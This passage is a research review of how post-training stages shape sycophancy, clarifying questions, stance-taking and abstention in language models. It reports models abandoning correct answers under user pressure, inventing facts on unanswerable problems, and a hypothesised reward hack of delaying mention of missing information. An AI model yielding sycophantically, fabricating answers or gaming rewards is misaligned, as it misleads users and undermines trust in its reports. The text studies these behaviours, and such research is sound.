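Adding a multiple of v while a model writes should make it more sycophantic, and subtracting v should make it less so. On 20 new prompts that invited flattery or false confirmation, adding v raised a judge's score for sycophancy from 23 to 50 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. The score for Olmo 3 barely moved, from 27 to 28. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect. This suggests that v can influence how sycophantic an answer is in two of the finished models.

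The researchers measured how strongly examples from each training stage activate the direction. Average activation was similar for SFT and preference data in SmolLM3, higher for preference data in Olmo 3, and higher for SFT data in Tülu 3. SFT used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference tuning, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every lineage came from SFT. This suggests that models are trained on more sycophantic text during SFT than during preference tuning, which supports the benchmark results.

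This evidence is weak, because a high score doesn't mean that an example teaches sycophancy. In Olmo 3, the top-scoring dataset consists of mathematics problems with invented characters. In a typical one, a farmer called Mr. Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cattle, and the answer just sets out the calculation. The researchers noticed that high-scoring data often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a pleasant tone. Strong steering also made models choose "Agree" more often, even when the user's stated view called for "Disagree".

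Another problem with the volume comparison is that DPO learns from the contrast within each pair, so the average score of preference data is weak evidence of what a model learns from it. In all three lineages the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones, as one would expect if preference tuning encouraged sycophancy. The reinforcement learning stages could not be compared because their developers published prompts without answers, so there is no activation evidence about the jump in Olmo 3's agreement after RLVR.

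Huang and Cai found that adding a direction of this kind changed how much a model yielded to the user overall but did not make it yield on the same questions as another model. Removing one barely changed which questions the model yielded on.

Steering changes a model after training, so it cannot show which part of training made the model sycophantic. To show that a dataset or training stage causes sycophancy, researchers would have to retrain the model with that part removed or altered, keep everything else the same, and compare the results.

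## Experiments that change the preference data

Researchers have also run controlled preference-tuning experiments, often starting several runs from one checkpoint and changing only the preference pairs or their labels. They have measured how often the resulting models ask questions, back down when challenged and take sides on contested topics.

### Questions before and after DPO

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) provided the first clear evidence about how often models ask questions, in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They counted three ways speakers check that they understand each other: clarifying questions about something already said, follow-up questions that ask for more, and plain acknowledgements such as "I see". They took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader,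 they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and had it write its own version, which GPT-4 then classified. Human supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages and a clarifying question in 3.1%. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 10.8% and never asked a clarifying question.

A model could match the human rate and still ask at the wrong moments, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa,

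κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often the model and the human make the same choice and pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. Suppose each asks a question at 10 of 100 turns, and 4 of those turns coincide. They then make the same choice at 88 turns, against 82 expected by chance, and κ is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33.

To find the cause of the gap, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B themselves, first with SFT on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from a language model. They saved ten checkpoints at each stage and measured their agreement with the human supporters in the emotional-support task. Agreement showed no trend during SFT but fell during DPO for all three acts. The correlation between training steps and agreement (κ) was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarification and −0.89 for acknowledgement.

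The table gives the rates as percentages of messages, with κ multiplied by 100.

| Act | Human rate | SFT rate | DPO rate | SFT agreement | DPO agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 18.5 | 15.3 |
| Clarifying question | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 12.4 | 9.8 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 | 12.1 | 19.1 | 26.9 | 19.3 |

Only follow-up questions became rarer, and the confidence intervals for their rates at the two stages overlap. Clarifying questions were so rare at both stages that their apparent increase means little. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model's questions and acknowledgements matched the human supporters' timing less well with more DPO, but not the broader claim that DPO stops models asking questions. DPO also started from the SFT checkpoint with the best agreement. The best of ten noisy measurements is usually somewhat too high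 by chance, which may explain part of the drop between the two stages, though not a steady decline during DPO.

Stronger evidence about rates came from Archangel, a collection of models that other researchers had trained to compare tuning methods. Its Llama 7B versions learned from human preferences. Averaged over the three acts, the rate fell by 12.1% after DPO and by 7.0% after PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. Agreement fell by about 40% with either method.

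The preference data may explain why. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of preferred answers contain a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. These figures count any question, even a closing offer of more help. The judge may also have rejected those answers for other reasons. For example, weaker models might ask more questions and also write worse answers. But DPO trains a model toward whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, so it could discourage questions even if they didn't affect the judge's ratings.

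### Human raters and AI judges

The drop in agreement occurred with both UltraFeedback's AI preferences and Archangel's human ones, so AI judges can't be the only cause. But the two experiments used different base models and prompts, so they can't show which kind of rater discourages questions more.

Human raters often disagree about which answer to an incomplete request is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In hand-coded samples of these disagreements, an underspecified request was a cause in 20% and 22% of cases, respectively. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One answer described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. Both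 were reasonable readings of what the user wanted.

This disagreement largely disappears when a developer trains a reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the difference in reward between two answers was smaller when people had disagreed about them. Standard reward models did slightly worse than chance at identifying the pairs people had disagreed about, even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's. Reward models that predicted a spread of scores did better. In one dataset, a language model acting as judge picked a winner about as often when people had disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they had agreed (73.1%).

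The judge also favoured answers that covered several readings over answers that asked for clarification. On a collection of underspecified requests, it gave the former an average of 8.48 out of 10 and the latter 6.94. Among 50 prompts from a public benchmark that were likely to divide raters, six had a response in which a model asked the user to clarify an underspecified request, and that response lost in five. Preference data from such a judge would teach a model to cover the possibilities instead of asking. People did not score the same answers, so the result does not establish that they would score clarifying questions more highly than the judge did.

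There is also a little evidence on flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that a set of human preferences activated their sycophancy direction less strongly than the SFT and preference data of all three lineages they studied. But people also wrote the answers in that set, which come from Reddit, so the low score could reflect how Reddit users write rather than what human raters prefer.

### Labels that teach a model to ask

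Changing the preference labels can reverse the effect of preference tuning on whether models ask clarifying questions. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* first trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to respond to short factual questions with a clarifying question. It then sampled several clarifying questions for each request and applied DPO with different labels. In one version, the labels came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. In another, simulated users who meant different things by the same request answered each clarifying question, and the question that led to more correct final answers across those users was labeled as preferred.

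Both versions used the same candidate questions, so only the labels can explain the difference. The F1 score here measures how well the final answers match the ones different users expected.

| Base model | After SFT | DPO, reward model's labels | DPO, labels from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

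The researchers also trained models that could either ask a clarifying question or answer directly. DPO with outcome labels raised the share of requests where the model asked from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. The labels did not favor asking, since ties went to the direct answer.

The Llama 2 model asked more often, but it was only slightly better than chance at identifying ambiguous questions. Its decisions matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. It was better at recognising when its own direct answer would be correct, at 61.9% compared with 55.4% for random asking. It seems to have learned more about when it was likely to be wrong than about when a request had several meanings.

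These results depend on simulated users and questions with short answers. In a study with human participants, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that training an assistant to clarify brought its results closer to the intended target and reduced its reasoning by about 1,550 tokens per round. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying questions as still rare in practice. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that even the models that asked most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

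### Learning from the difference between two answers

The Olmo 3 developers' method of preferring a large model's answers to a small model's is called delta learning. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one, even if it is no better than what the model being trained can already write, because preference tuning can push the model further in the direction of the difference between the two answers.

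They demonstrated this with a trivial feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

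SFT made the model's answers more like the training examples. DPO on pairs that differed by one heading made the model turn nearly every word into a heading, though no training answer had more than three headings. Reversing the preference labels had the opposite effect, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect.

The same principle works for general ability. Geng and colleagues applied DPO to the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, preferring answers from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to those from one with 1.5 billion. The resulting model matched the official Tülu 3 model on a set of 11 benchmarks, without GPT-4o's judgements or any answers from large models. But DPO may also amplify differences between the two teacher models other than ability.

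### Agreement carried by neutral pairs

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found such a side effect in Olmo 3 Instruct. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. A simulated user then objected in one of eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again", without naming another answer. The SFT checkpoint abandoned its correct answer 12.5% of the time, the DPO checkpoint 31.6% and the final model, after RLVR, 33.0%.

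An objection like this is itself underspecified, because it doesn't include what is wrong. A model might sensibly ask for the reason, but the models here had to respond with a single letter. The test therefore measures which answer a model chooses when it can't ask for the reason or explain its choice.

Repeating DPO on only the pairs chosen by GPT models raised the SFT checkpoint's rate to 21.1%. Using only the delta-learning pairs, in which Qwen 3 32B's answers are preferred to Qwen 3 0.6B's, raised it to 38.1%. With the labels of the delta-learning pairs reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%, but this also damaged the model, which scored 39% on the full set of exam questions instead of 56%.

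Almost none of the pairs show an assistant yielding to a user. Only 4% contain more than one exchange, and the researchers found 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact. Both answers made the requested change in all 11. A judge model found that 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's position. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Shapira and colleagues' account, in which ratings favor agreement and training amplifies it, therefore does not explain this case.

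Blank and colleagues' explanation follows from how DPO interprets labels. Suppose model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one. Given two answers y₁ and y₂, one from each model, Bayes' rule gives

P(y₁ is from C) = σ(ln[p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)] − ln[p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂)])

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward ln(p_C/p_R). Training on these labels therefore rewards a reply for being more typical of C than of R, whether or not it is better. The Qwen 3 32B model gave way in 13.6% of the test conversations and the 0.6B model in 0.6%, so giving way was about 23 times as typical of C as of R. The trained model gave way more often than either teacher, much as the bold-heading model wrote more headings than any of its examples contained.

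The formula applies directly only to the kinds of conversation in the training data, and few of those conversations include objections. The model must have generalised from other differences between the teachers, which the experiment doesn't identify. To test the explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on pairs from different teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The explanation fits some of these models better than others.

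| Preferred teacher, rate | Rejected teacher, rate | Log ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, 13.6% | Qwen 3 0.6B, 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| OLMo-2 7B, 46.4% | OLMo-2 32B, 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 26.3% | Llama 3.2 1B, 24.2% | 0.1 | 21.9% |
| OLMo-2 32B, 27.1% | OLMo-2 7B, 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, 0.6% | Qwen 3 32B, 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The OLMo-2 teachers are the most informative because the smaller, weaker one gives way more often. Preferring its answers made the student more likely to give way, so the effect does not come only from preferring the more capable teacher. The Llama result is a problem for the theory because the two teachers gave way at nearly the same rate, yet the student's rate rose by more than nine points from 12.5%. Some other difference between larger and smaller models probably contributes.

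The signal is also hard to remove. Dropping up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked to the behaviour had little effect. Training on random subsets of the delta-learning pairs raised the rate gradually, to 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. This is consistent with many pairs each contributing a little.

### Two results from the same checkpoints

Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that most of Olmo 3 Instruct's sycophancy was in place after SFT, and that DPO added only 2 to 4 points. Blank and colleagues measured an increase of 19 points at the same stage of the same lineage. The results could differ because of the tests, the models' training data or the baselines. Blank and colleagues also used a second set of objections that named a wrong answer, and those results help to separate these explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers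 that each checkpoint abandoned.

| Checkpoint | No other answer named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| Olmo 3 DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 |
| Olmo 3 final | 33.0 | 94.5 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 11.4 | 71.4 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| Tülu 3 final | 5.3 | 65.7 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, then DPO on Qwen 3 pairs | 27.0 | 59.7 |

Differences between the tests explain most of the disagreement about Olmo 3. When the objection names a wrong answer, the SFT checkpoint already gives way almost every time, so DPO can add little. DPO also changed little in Yang, Zehr and colleagues' factual benchmark, where the rebuttals support a particular answer. SFT therefore accounts for most of the model's tendency to give way under this kind of pressure, while DPO more than doubles it under another.

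The preference data explain why Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 differ. Both studies found that Tülu 3 gave way to factual objections less often after its official DPO stage, which used answers from many models and GPT-4o's judgements. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and prompts but replaced the answers with Qwen 3 pairs. The rate at which it gave way to unspecific objections then rose from 11.4% to 27.0%. It gave way less often than before when the user named a wrong answer, so the new pairs did not make it more compliant in general.

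The low starting rate matters less, but it makes the increase seem larger. Only 1,032 of about 14,000 questions were easy enough for all the models to answer correctly, and models probably rarely change such answers. A rate that starts at 12.5% can easily double. Blank and colleagues also did not test the base models, so their results can't show how much of the behaviour existed before SFT.

### Taking sides on contested questions

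A question such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" doesn't say whether the person wants an opinion, arguments for one side or a neutral overview. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studied which training stage determines the model's choice. The researchers trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and asked checkpoints saved during training 550 questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o rated each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the researchers tracked the average probability of each stance.

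Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the model's stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the data, since about 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

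Preference tuning on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences, then changed the stances much less. Most changes were below 0.2, but support on climate questions rose by 0.27 with UltraFeedback and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is a little too strong given that rise. The preferred and rejected answers in both datasets took similar stances and differed mainly in style, so the labels contained little information about which side to take.

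To test this explanation, the researchers had a large Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. Training the Llama model with DPO to prefer the supporting answers raised its support on immigration by 0.53. Training it to prefer the opposing answers moved it only part of the way toward opposition, because the SFT model rarely took that side. Preference tuning can therefore change a model's stances considerably when the pairs differ in stance, but strengthening an existing tendency is easier than reversing it.

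UltraFeedback fits the same explanation in the Mistral experiment. Its preferred and rejected answers differ in how often they contain questions but hardly in stance, and tuning on it affected the model's use of questions more clearly than its stances. But Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs made the model give way more often even though they showed no visible difference in agreement. Each answer in those pairs came from one of two fixed teachers, so even subtle differences pointed the same way in every pair. In datasets with answers from many models, these differences may partly cancel out. A developer who checks preference pairs only for visible bias could therefore miss an effect of the choice of teachers.

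### The method's share of the effect

Reversing the preference labels while keeping the same prompts, answers and training method also reversed the changes in how many headings the models used and how often they gave way. Preference tuning therefore doesn't inherently make models ask less or agree more. The direction of change depends on how the preferred and rejected answers differ, including in ways nobody intended to reward.

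Training that contrasts better and worse answers can amplify a tendency well beyond the examples in the data, while SFT mostly teaches a model to imitate them. Blank and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint on its preference data with six contrastive methods other than DPO, and the resulting models gave way at least as often as the DPO checkpoint. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised the rate to only 21.3%.

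How far a model moves also depends on the algorithm and its settings. In training on Bhatia and colleagues' supporting answers, PPO left support on immigration unchanged, while SimPO raised it by 0.15 and DPO by 0.53. PPO moved the model further when the researchers weakened the penalty for leaving the SFT checkpoint. The ranking of methods differs between studies. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the model gave way more often after SimPO (39.2%) than after DPO (31.6%).

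None of these experiments compared equally capable teachers that differ in how often they ask for missing information. If the teacher explanation also applies to asking questions, training a student to prefer the answers of the teacher that asks more should make the student ask more, even if none of the training prompts is ambiguous.

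## Experiments with verifiable rewards: missing information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In its introductory example, a dog's owner tells an assistant that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The owner hasn't mentioned the dog's weight, so a good assistant would ask for it or explain how to work out the dose.

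An attentive assistant could find the archivist's 300-word limit earlier in the conversation, but it could not work out the weight from the owner's message. Most experiments of this kind therefore test whether a model guesses at missing facts, not whether it can infer what someone wants.

The benchmark distinguishes underspecified context, where the background lacks a necessary fact, from underspecified intent, where the question is unclear. It also covers questions with false premises, unknown answers, outdated information or no objective answer. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A judge model labels each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. "I don't know", a request for clarification and an answer for each possible reading all count as abstention, so the score doesn't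 show which of these a model did.

### Abstention across the Tülu 3 checkpoints

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Llama 3.1 base models and the three Tülu 3 checkpoints trained from them. The table gives averages over all the datasets. Accuracy covers only the questions that have an answer.

| Checkpoint | Recall, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
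| SFT | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| RLVR | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

SFT and DPO made abstention more common in most scenarios, but recall fell sharply at SFT for underspecified context, the scenario closest to the prednisone question. This scenario accounts for 12 of the benchmark's 30 sets of questions, counting subsets separately, which probably explains why the smaller model's average barely changed at that stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data contain too few prompts with missing context. Their explanation fits the theory that a model learns from demonstrations how often to ask.

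Some of the gains elsewhere may come from training on questions similar to those in the test. The noncompliance examples in Tülu 3's SFT data are the training split of CoCoNot, and the benchmark includes other CoCoNot questions.

RLVR then lowered recall by 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one. The guess-or-ask calculation predicts a drop, but these drops are tiny compared with the differences between training recipes. For example, Meta's assistant, built on the same 8-billion-parameter base with repeated rounds of SFT and DPO, scores 0.66, while the final Tülu 3 model scores 0.51.

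### A larger drop in distilled models

The benchmark is better known for its result on reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the ordinary assistants their developers trained them from. Recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 for the DeepSeek model and from 0.71 to 0.43 for s1.1, an average drop of 24 percentage points. It also fell on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training is supposed to help most.

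Both models are distilled, so the 24-point drop does not isolate the effect of RLVR. Distillation may have passed on the behavior from their teacher models, or the training data may have contained only worked solutions to complete problems, from which the models learned that every problem has a solution.

Models that went through large-scale reinforcement learning show a smaller and less consistent difference. OpenAI's o1 scores 0.66 on the benchmark, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. In tests by Liang and colleagues, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 abstained less often than its direct-answering V3 on all three sets of unanswerable questions, by 6, 8 and 22 points. The models in each pair also differ in the rest of their post-training, which makes the cause hard to identify.

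### Training on complete problems only

Shi and colleagues ran a cleaner test by measuring the same models before and after reinforcement learning, with no other training stage in between. They used PPO to train four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had no instruction tuning. The other two were the assistants Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

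Every question came with an invitation to reply "I don't know", but all four models refused unanswerable questions less often after training. On UMWP, a set of word problems that people had edited to make them unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Two of the models had never been preference-tuned, so preference tuning can't explain their decline, although they rarely refused to begin with.

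The researchers then repeated the training with some of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. The reward was

r = 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem

r = 1 for "I don't know" in reply to an unanswerable one

r = 0 for anything else

In the original run, the second line never applied, so "I don't know" always earned 0. When 10% of the problems are unanswerable, a model that always refuses earns an average of 0.1. One that always answers, and is right on 70% of the answerable problems, earns 0.63. To earn more, it has to identify the unanswerable problems. The table shows the result of replacing 10% of the training problems.

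| Model | UMWP refusal, complete problems only | UMWP refusal, 10% replaced | GSM8K accuracy, complete problems only | GSM8K accuracy, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Three models changed greatly with only a small loss in accuracy. The smallest model reached about 0.9 on the unanswerable tests only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems dropped from about 0.55 to 0.45.

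Faulty labels could explain part of the drop in accuracy on solvable problems. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and about 87% of a checked sample of 300 were correct. Training on the rest could teach a model to refuse problems it could have solved.

The training also raised the refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, from 0.09 to 0.99 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have scored just as well.

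Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, ran a similar comparison on newer models and got less uniform results. They gave the models 274 problems with a missing premise and scored the replies from 0 (an invented answer) to 100 (asking about the missing fact). PPO on complete problems lowered the average score from 22.8 to 8.7 in Qwen3-8B and from 29.2 to 5.3 in Qwen3-14B, but raised it from 3.3 to 6.2 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Qwen models had first gone through SFT on the researchers' synthetic data, so PPO may have undone what that stage taught. The Llama model had skipped that stage, and its score was already low before PPO.

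Tong and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-8B would say "I don't know" when invited to. Its abstention score on UMWP was 72.6% before PPO and 74.1% after, which seems to contradict the earlier study. One possible reason is that Shi and colleagues attached the invitation to every training problem, whereas Tong and colleagues describe it as part of the test. All of Shi and colleagues' training problems had answers, so saying "I don't know" was never rewarded, and the models may have learned to ignore the invitation.

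### The erased number

An example from Shi and colleagues shows how a model can do all the algebra correctly and still invent a fact. In the original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, or 602/17. The task is to find the erased number.

If there are n numbers, the n − 1 left after one is erased must add up to a whole number, so n − 1 must be a multiple of 17. For numbers starting at 1, an average near 35.4 means n is about 70, and only n = 69 fits. The numbers from 1 to 69 add up to 2,415 and the remaining 68 add up to 2,408, so the erased number is 7.

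The altered version leaves out that the numbers start with 1. After training on complete problems only, the model assumed that there were 18 numbers. It called the first one a and the erased one a + m, and wrote

18a + 153 − (a + m) = 602

m = 17a − 449

Since m must lie between 0 and 17, a must be 27 and m must be 10, so the erased number is 37. This is correct for 18 numbers, but the problem doesn't specify how many numbers there are.

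The same reasoning works for other lengths. If n − 1 = 17k and the first number is a, the erased number is

a + k[17a + 17(17k + 1)/2 − 602]

The expression in square brackets must lie between 0 and 17 for the erased number to be on the board. With positive integers, this leaves four possibilities.

| Numbers on the board | How many | Erased number |
|---|---|---|
| 27 to 44 | 18 | 37 |
| 18 to 52 | 35 | 21 |
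| 10 to 61 | 52 | 40 |
| 1 to 69 | 69 | 7 |

The model trained with unanswerable problems replied "I don't know", saying that infinitely many combinations would give the same average. Only four would, but the conclusion is right. The reward depended only on the conclusion, so a faulty reason for abstaining scored the same as a sound one. A more useful reply would have listed the four possibilities or asked where the numbers started, but either would have scored 0.

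### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that names a dose for the dog may have overlooked the missing weight, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of the second, because the judge found more expressions of uncertainty when they showed it the chain of reasoning as well as the final answer. Some of these expressions were probably habit, since seeing the reasoning also led the judge to mark more responses to answerable questions as abstentions, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

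Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five open reasoning models on Shi and colleagues' unanswerable problems. They told the models to make no additional assumptions and to say "I don't know" if information was missing, but the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the problems. In some failures, the model invented an answer. In others, it kept reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information.

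The researchers interrupted the failed attempts at intermediate points and asked for an immediate answer. The model could then abstain correctly in more than half of the attempts that would have run out of tokens, but less often in those that would have ended in an invented answer. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. Because that request reveals that something is wrong with the question, this result shows only that a model can find the gap once told that one exists.

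Their second test does not depend on asking the model anything. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on a model's internal activations during reasoning. If x is the list of activations at one token and θ a list of learned weights, the probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable as

p = σ(θ · x)

The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were right more than 80% of the time by the end. So this information was present in the activations even when the final answer didn't reflect it. But a probe can succeed by using signs of hesitation in the reasoning, or oddities in how o3-mini rewrote the problems, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model had settled on a judgement and then acted against it.

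Liu and colleagues measured how confidently the models wrote "I don't know" at the interruptions and found lower confidence in attempts that ended in failure. "Err knowingly" may therefore be too strong. The models seem to have had some evidence that information was missing, but not enough to outweigh a strong tendency to finish the problem.

An intervention used that evidence during generation, monitoring a model's activations and encouraging the model to abstain when they indicated an unanswerable question. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstention rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by only about one percentage point. The intervention required no retraining, so the model must already have had much of what it needed to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones.

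### Longer reasoning and changed rewards

Researchers can separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of training by varying reasoning length in the same model, or by varying the reward while reasoning length stays about the same.

Kirichenko and colleagues varied how long s1.1 could reason, cutting it off at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, it became more accurate on answerable problems, but its recall for unanswerable ones stayed flat on altered GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP. The pattern was less clear for o1. On altered science questions, it scored 0.63 at low reasoning effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. On the altered GSM8K problems, it scored about 0.95 at all three settings.

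Liu and colleagues' comparisons are consistent with the s1.1 result. One existing method stops a model's reasoning once its interim answers agree. It reduced Qwen3-8B's average output on unanswerable problems from 4,411 tokens to 1,710 and raised abstention from 47% to 66%, with almost no change in accuracy on answerable ones. Some of the increase in abstention presumably comes from attempts that would otherwise have run out of tokens.

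Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) changed the reward instead. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, they trained four reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the model correctly answered or abstained. The models abstained more often, although their average reasoning on unanswerable questions shrank only from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens. Long reasoning therefore does not prevent a model from abstaining. If a model treats every problem as answerable, though, longer reasoning seems to give it more opportunities to construct an answer.

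The same researchers found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-tuned versions of those models were, on average, better at abstaining. They attribute the difference to reasoning training, which is reasonable, but reasoning training here can include SFT and distillation as well as RLVR.

### Rewards for stopping, explaining and asking

Tsvilodub and colleagues also designed a reward to make models stop reasoning once they had found a gap. A judge model had marked the first sentence in each chain of reasoning that mentioned missing information, and this sentence came within roughly the first quarter of the text. The prompt had warned the models that something might be missing, so they didn't have to consider that possibility unprompted. Still, most of the reasoning after the marked sentence seemed redundant. In a small study, people took about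 as long over incomplete questions as over complete ones.

If the reasoning has n sentences and the k-th is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices in the fifth of 20 sentences that the dog's weight is missing, and eventually abstains. It earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops after the sixth sentence, it earns about 0.92. It could also earn more by waiting until the nineteenth sentence to mention the gap, which would be reward hacking. The models did not learn to do this: their reasoning became shorter, and the gap appeared at about the same point or earlier.

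Average reasoning length fell by 44%, and answer accuracy by only 0.03. Penalising length directly shortened the reasoning much more but lowered accuracy by 0.09. Tsvilodub and colleagues report the average improvement in abstention as 0.175 in their results and as 14.7% in their summary. The reward based only on correctness also raised abstention, with a slightly smaller loss of accuracy, so the main benefit of the more elaborate reward is shorter reasoning.

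Abstaining is more helpful when the model also identifies what is missing. Liang and colleagues built this into the reward for Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model. On an unanswerable question, the model receives 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a small verifier model judges that its explanation matches a reference. On an answerable question, it receives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know". It receives a separate point for correct formatting on both kinds of question.

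The penalty makes the model more reluctant to abstain. Let q be the probability that a question is unanswerable, p the chance of answering it correctly if it isn't, and c the reward for a justified abstention. Abstaining is better when

qc − (1 − q) > (1 − q)p

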